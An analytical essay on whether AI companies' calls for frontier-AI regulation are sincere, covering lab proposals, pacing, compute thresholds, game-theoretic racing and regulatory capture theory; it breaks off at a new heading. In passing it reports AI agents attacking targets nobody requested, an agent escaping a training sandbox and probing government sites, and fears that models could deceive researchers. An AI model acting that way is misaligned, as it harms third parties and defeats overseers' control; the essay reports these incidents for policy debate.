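# Whether AI companies' calls for regulation are sincere, and what that regulation would cover

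## What the AI companies have asked for since 2023

Since May 2023 the heads of the leading American AI companies have asked governments, in testimony, essays and policy papers, to regulate the most capable AI systems. The main companies, known in the field as labs, are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX. Their requests have changed several times, from licences to disclosure rules to limits on the speed of progress. Many officials, investors and commentators doubt that the companies mean it. These critics usually accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

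### From chips to customers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change over time. Claude 2, which Anthropic launched in July 2023, was state of the art that summer but would be far behind the frontier now.

To train such a model, a lab buys or rents thousands of specialised chips and runs them for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The lab's staff then use the model internally to write code or run experiments, sometimes for months, and the lab may never release it. If the lab does release the model, it either sells access through an app or a programming interface or publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify, which makes the model open-weight. A government can regulate any of these stages. However, a rule about release doesn't cover models used only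 inside the company, and those models now matter a good deal because labs use them to help build their successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 Madison Mills of Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

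A rough formula that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the US Senate shows most clearly why so much of the debate is about chips. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the effectiveness of the algorithms was doubling roughly every year. Together, these rates imply that the product grows between sixfold and twentyfold a year. That is a rough figure from 2023, and a twentyfold increase in the product does not make a model twenty times as useful, but it explains why he urged senators to write policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later.

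A compute threshold is an attempt to turn the formula into law. Lawmakers pick an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and regulate only the models above it. The count is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds of training. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab can estimate this before training begins, and nobody first has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. The weakness is Amodei's third factor. If algorithms get twice as effective every year, the same number of FLOP produces a stronger model every year, so a fixed threshold comes to represent a higher level of capability than lawmakers intended.

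Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. It matters here because California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws before Congress passed any. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or the most that any state may demand (a ceiling). OpenAI favours a single national regime in which federal agencies lead the testing of the most advanced systems, arguing that no state can fully replicate those agencies' expertise, resources and access. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage in which Amodei recalls publicly fighting a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation and put no federal rules in its place.

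### The requests

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised Altman to reporters as "night and day compared to other CEOs". Senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, backed the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Congress never created one.

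Amodei testified to the same subcommittee ten weeks later. Seven companies had just made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, and Amodei wanted legislation to go further. He proposed requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the testing. He said standards this strict might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

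By 2025 Anthropic was asking for much less. It supported transparency laws, which require a developer to disclose its safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, but not to pass any test. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives two reasons. The first is that disclosure was the right policy for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Amodei argued that an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would gather evidence for a better law later. The second is political. Such measures "have felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers saw AI as one more consumer technology. Both reasons are somewhat hard to reconcile with his call for mandatory tests in July 2023, when the risks were even less clear. Semafor reported that in January 2026 Amodei's list still included transparency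 rules, along with controls on chip exports to China and research into safe AI.

In the summer of 2026, the requests became firmer. Amodei wrote that it was time for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release. He attributed the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the security community. On 3 June, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, summarized the blueprint's approach to the states as writing their existing laws into federal law and then preempting them. Altman was in Washington that week meeting congressional leaders. His colleague Chris Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was pleased with the order but would press Trump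 to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian federal body, test models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This was quite different from OpenAI's position in 2023. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked the CAISI plan because it would keep testing from turning into a licensing regime.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the third plan, a US-led standards body that would independently test the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the three plans. All three would have outsiders test frontier models before release, and would have one American-led body set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. The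 plans differ in how much power they would give the government.

Earlier requests had mostly concerned tests, but on 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defined pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident that summer, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and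 an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

He also wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. This can be reconciled with his testimony that year, despite the apparent conflict. In 2023 he accepted a slowdown as a possible consequence of strict tests, while in 2026 he wanted the slowdown itself, to allow more time for research.

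The leaders of the other labs backed the essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. and that Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, which was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. but said that "the details need working through". In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At the end of the month, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

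In 2026, it was still unclear what the companies wanted. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

The latest round came on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, including pacing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is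 no path forward without regulation".

The two longer statements differ on whether to rely on law or on agreement among the labs. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men wanted the labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. The limits would also evolve over time. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment that borrows OpenAI's title, called this a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, but someone other than the labs does need to decide when an evolving limit moves.

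### How officials and critics took it

By the autumn of 2026, warmth like Blumenthal's in 2023 was rare, but demand for rules had grown. Berkowitz described a public panicked about doom scenarios and hostile to data centres. Berkowitz also described legislators pleading with the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session and act, 51 days before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suspected that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

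TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion piece published on 16 September, quotes the Vice-President in its headline. It complained that none of the executives had named a forthcoming model that would arrive later as a result. The complaint was fair at the time, but Amodei partly answered it on 30 November by saying that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the start of pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next one by six weeks.

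David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had set a similar test on the night of the September essay. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, their appeals would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". The delay did not persuade him. VandeHei and Allen report that he still called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, because its fixed costs would suit giants and crush the makers of small custom models. VandeHei and Allen themselves thought that "maybe we should believe them", and noted that eleven weeks of appeals had produced no new laws.

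*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) gives reasons for the distrust. Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing a share offering expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The outside experts who might check the labs had often worked for them or used their models for free, and sceptics pointed to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluator it had suggested. Business leaders who rely on cheap open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, feared that any control regime would end in a ban on them. Some in the administration and in venture capital saw a slowdown brokered by the leading labs as a way for those labs to preserve their lead. The headline includes the claim that "no one trusts AI companies", but Olson cites no survey. The distrustful parties he describes are mainly officials, investors and rivals, several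 of whom stand to lose from the rules in question.

Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was driving a race to the bottom, and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he asked why an industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning the race. He advised taking Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

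### Three senses of sincerity

The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, said that Amodei was surely sincere and also that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Nothing in that is contradictory, but "sincere" there covers only what Amodei thinks. Three things need separate tests:

- **Belief**: the lab thinks the danger is real.
- **Preference**: the lab wants a binding rule, even at a cost to itself.
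- **Conduct**: the lab works for such a rule when a text is on the table.

Someone who fears a technology may still not want it regulated, because he may trust his own company with it more than any regulator. It also matters whether a rule would hurt the company that supports it. In his September essay, Amodei commended coordinated pacing because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab may have excellent reasons for wanting such a rule, but its support is weak evidence of sincerity because a purely self-interested leader might want the rule too.

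The labs' plan for their own standards body shows how a company can do well on one test and badly on another. In their plans of June and July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all asked for a body with power to restrict access to dangerous models. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the labs had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly planned their own authority, modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, reports that they are proceeding "without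 government oversight". FINRA has force because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and the law requires most brokers to belong. A body without such backing could not compel a rival that declined to join.

Even if Hassabis fears the technology and meant what he asked for in July, Google can still be faulted for its conduct, because in September it was putting its effort into a private body that bound nobody by law. This should count only slightly against the company, since Congress had passed nothing, a private body could open sooner than a federal agency, and a company can build one while supporting the other. How a lab behaves towards an actual bill is better evidence, because a bill specifies what the lab would have to give up.

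## The case that the calls are sincere

AI labs say they fear where the technology is heading, but that none of them can slow down alone without falling behind rivals who may be less careful. Only a rule that binds all of them would therefore let any of them slow down. If this is right, a lab can sincerely ask for regulation while building AI as fast as it can.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The statement said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown, which it said the world still lacks. It did not ask the government to order a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's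 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation as one in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

### A game between two labs

Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are the labs' scores for each outcome, with A's first. They include everything a lab cares about, from market position to the risk of catastrophe.

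| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Either way, A gets one more point by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

Now suppose that a law penalises racing, and that a lab which races can expect to lose 1.5 points.

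| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With the penalty, slowing is half a point better whatever the other lab does, so both labs slow and get 3 points each. Any expected penalty above one point has this effect. The law makes both labs better off without changing their values, so even a lab that is racing today has a good reason to lobby for it.

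The expected penalty is the penalty times the chance of getting caught. A five-point penalty with a 30% chance of detection gives the 1.5 points above. With a 10% chance, it gives only half a point, and both labs go back to racing. This is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. OpenAI's statement of 30 November argued that cautious labs need shared rules so that they are not left behind, but Constantin points out that it did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. With no penalty, the numbers are the same as in the first table.

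The labs might manage without a law if they faced the same choice repeatedly and each could see what the other had done. Each could then threaten to race forever if the other cheated. A lab that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so the threat works as long as the lab values each round at least half as much as the one before it. Recursive self-improvement makes the threat hard to rely on, because a lab that gets ahead might stay ahead for good, leaving no later rounds in which to punish it. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

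The game shows that the labs' behaviour is consistent with fear, but not that fear is the cause. The result depends on both labs preferring that everyone slows (3) rather than that everyone races (2). Fear of a catastrophe would produce that preference, but so would an ordinary wish to compete less hard, and members of a cartel would have the same preference. The result also depends on the law applying to every player. American labs and officials worry that a slowdown at home would give China the lead, and Axios reports that open-weight models there are closing the gap.

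### "They could stop"

The most common objection is that a company afraid of its own product could stop making it without a law. Landymore (2026) made this point as a joke, writing "If only there was someone who could do something about it" in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

The labs can answer by pointing to the 1 in the table, since a lab that stops alone gives up its position while the others carry on. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". It also reports that outside researchers doubted one lab's slowdown would change much.

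This is a reasonable answer, but it explains only why stopping is expensive. A company that really expected a catastrophe might accept a large loss to avoid causing it. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so his position isn't that he would stop if his rivals did. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Altman and Brockman made a similar promise the same day, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Such promises are hard to test until someone says what evidence would trigger them.

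Some of the sharpest critics share the labs' fear and think the labs do too little about it. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then a hard push for an international deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the group thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China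 would allow.

### The race to the top

Amodei's reason for staying in the race is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would build carefully, publish its safety methods so that others could adopt them, and attract the best people by behaving responsibly, until its competitors had to match it. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

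In the game, recruits and customers would then impose the penalty that a law otherwise would. If they reduced the payoff from racing by more than a point, the labs would need no law. Amodei still calls these pressures very strong, but his request for legislation suggests he doesn't think they are strong enough.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz gives this more weight, arguing that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the trade is a poor one. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. Amodei's main evidence is his own experience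 of hiring, which outsiders can't easily check.

### Warnings from before the money, and from the staff

The founders of OpenAI were worried about losing control of AI in 2015, when they had no product to sell. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that they chose a nonprofit because they thought it was the most trustworthy structure for building and safeguarding AI with broad human abilities. In 2017 Altman said that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this remark against him in criticizing OpenAI's later restructuring. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

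These warnings are good evidence of belief at the time, because nobody wrote them to help sell shares in 2026. They are much weaker evidence of what the same people would give up now. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI after helping to lead its work on controlling superhuman AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By then, OpenAI's leaders had decided that the best way to make the technology safe was to release it to many people and let them find its flaws. That view may be sincere, but it also suits a company with products to sell.

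Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some thought researchers would find a way to control the strongest models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. One researcher said that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would fail.

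This is useful evidence because the employees' pay depends on selling the models they say are unsafe. But not all of it favors their employers. Employees who know what release would involve told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The sources were anonymous, and we can't tell from two dozen people what share of the staff agrees with them.

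Many more people signed the July petition, but signing it took less courage than it might seem. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so OpenAI's employees were not defying their chief executive by signing. Some went further than the petition did, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

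### What the labs have given up

A lab that doesn't fear AI could still publish an essay about its dangers, so stronger evidence of sincerity would be a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would avoid because it would lose more than it gained from being trusted. Suppose that any lab gains 10 from being believed, through friendlier legislators and easier recruitment, and that a pause loses it 15 in progress. An insincere lab would end up 5 behind, so it wouldn't pause. A sincere lab that also values the safety work it does during the pause at 8 would end up 3 ahead. But if the pause loses only 6 in progress, both kinds of lab will do it, and pausing won't show whether a lab is sincere. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much a company gave up and whether a company without any fear would have had another reason to do the same.

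OpenAI halted training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first halt followed the Hugging Face incident in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's response had included pausing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on products continued. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models, which is a lasting expense.

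The second pause came in late September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment used in training. According to Constantin, the pause covered training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 28 September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

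OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It probably did, but the company had other reasons to stop. Its agents had got out of their test environments, and any business would want to fix that before they did something worse. In August Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called OpenAI's effort legitimate, and argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping them would also be a commercial reason to pause. Computing capacity was scarce too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones, so a training pause may have freed some chips for customers.

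The first pause is the better evidence, because OpenAI partly slowed down while its main rival did not, which is the choice that scores 1 in the game. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI disclosed the pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay.

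Amodei said that Anthropic delayed pretraining for six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. This makes it clearer evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses, since Anthropic wasn't repairing damage from an accident.

The delay was also a small sacrifice by one important measure. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic can fairly reply that the delay was for better security and alignment, which the arrival date of dangerous capabilities doesn't measure. A six-week delay might also cost it sales, but investors did not seem alarmed.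 Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but a ruinous sacrifice would normally push them down.

**The 14-day wait.** Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company can still use the new model for safety research immediately, and its older models for anything. There are two sets of estimates of how much such a wait would achieve. The second comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence.

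| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait achieves so little because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even his proposed legal minimum would add only about four months.

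The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He acknowledged this, and called the wait a small first step and an experiment. It could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap fits the race argument, since a lab should do less on its own than it would accept if every lab had to do it. But a company that wanted credit for a strict proposal without expecting to live under it would behave the same way. In September President Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so asking for a strict law carried little risk of getting one soon. Lengthening the wait, or keeping to it while a rival pulled ahead, would be stronger evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

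**Embedded evaluators.** On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organisations in its safeguards. The companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

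Giving outsiders access is risky for a company with something to hide, particularly because METR will publish its assessments. The access is also more useful than a test just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

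How much Anthropic is risking depends on what METR can do with unfavorable findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to the labs, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic can also require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. His November principles for legislation would legally require every frontier lab, including Anthropic, to give evaluators this access.

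## The case that regulation would protect the largest companies

A law requiring every frontier lab to admit evaluators would bind Anthropic and any smaller company that met the law's definition of a frontier lab. A duty that costs a large company almost nothing can be a serious expense for a small one, so critics suspect that the labs are asking for rules their rivals can't afford.

### Why an industry might want regulation

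The suspicion that regulation protects established companies long predates the debate over AI. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would often prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because new firms would arrive to share the subsidy until little was left for the firms that had won it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

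Stigler also described rules aimed at a substitute product. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. States with longer average rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways less, tended to allow heavier trucks.

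Stigler's theory has limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now identified with the idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler himself found that politics often favours small firms. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. Regulation may therefore benefit an industry without benefiting its largest companies most.

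Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. They imagined one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If a rule raises the fringe's costs, the small firms produce less, the market price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. It gains if the price goes up by more than its own average cost, which happens when:

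ΔAC ÷ ΔMC < 1 ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × εₛ])

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's cost of producing one more unit. σ is the dominant firm's market share, while ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the fringe's output respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side is one half. A rule that adds a dollar to the fringe's cost of producing one more unit is then profitable for the dominant firm if it adds less than 50 cents to that firm's average cost. If the dominant firm has 80% of the market, the limit falls to about 29 cents, because such a small fringe has little effect on the price.

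The formula does not quite fit AI safety rules. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the classic work dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. The cost of an annual audit is mostly fixed, so a startup that pays it and stays in business has no new reason to charge each customer more. Fixed costs therefore protect the leaders mainly by driving rivals out or deterring new ones, and evidence of the effect would be closures and startups that never appear.

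Neither theory explains why the public would go along with such rules. The economist Bruce Yandle took up that question in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. In his explanation, Baptists support Sunday closing laws for bars and liquor stores on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. The Baptists supply the public reason for a law that benefits both groups.

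The Baptists in this story could be right about alcohol. A single lab could also be both Baptist and bootlegger, with researchers who fear the technology and finance staff who like the rule. The capture argument is therefore a reason to distrust a lab's preference for the rule, but not to doubt that it believes in the danger.

### The argument applied to AI

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said the same month that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller company that makes models for businesses, made the milder complaint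 that talk of doomsday distracted people from harm AI was already causing. LeCun and Gomez had commercial interests of their own, since Meta was giving its models away and Cohere competed with the leading labs.

Critics made the charge again in September 2026. Jordan Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that they saw both Amodei's pacing essay and OpenAI's call nine days later for American-led technical standards as partly designed to entrench the leading companies. Gregory Lyakhov's opinion piece in The Patriot Post, *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026), describes a second possible advantage. If the government decides which models are safe enough to release, a company whose model does harm can point to the government's approval.

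Sacks has made the argument most persistently. VandeHei and Allen quote him complaining that Amodei's November plan imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, but did "not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses. His objection makes sense if the rule applies separately to each model. If compliance cost $2 million per model, a lab with five models would pay $10 million, while a supplier that had adapted a hundred models for a hundred clients would pay $200 million. If the rule applied to each company, or did not count an adapted model as a new one, the supplier's disadvantage would mostly disappear.

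Sacks also objects to the compute threshold. In October he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold.

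He prefers product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does, to a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability is attractive because a harmless startup pays little. But a startup worth $50 million can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

Sacks comes from venture capital, which profits from startups, and he doubts that the danger is great. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). But 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his September interview with Bloomberg, reports that he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet thought transparency and audit standards were a good idea if the auditors had no ties to any AI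 company. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about who must comply and who does the auditing, and a bill could settle those questions while keeping safety rules.

### What a $20 million rule would cost

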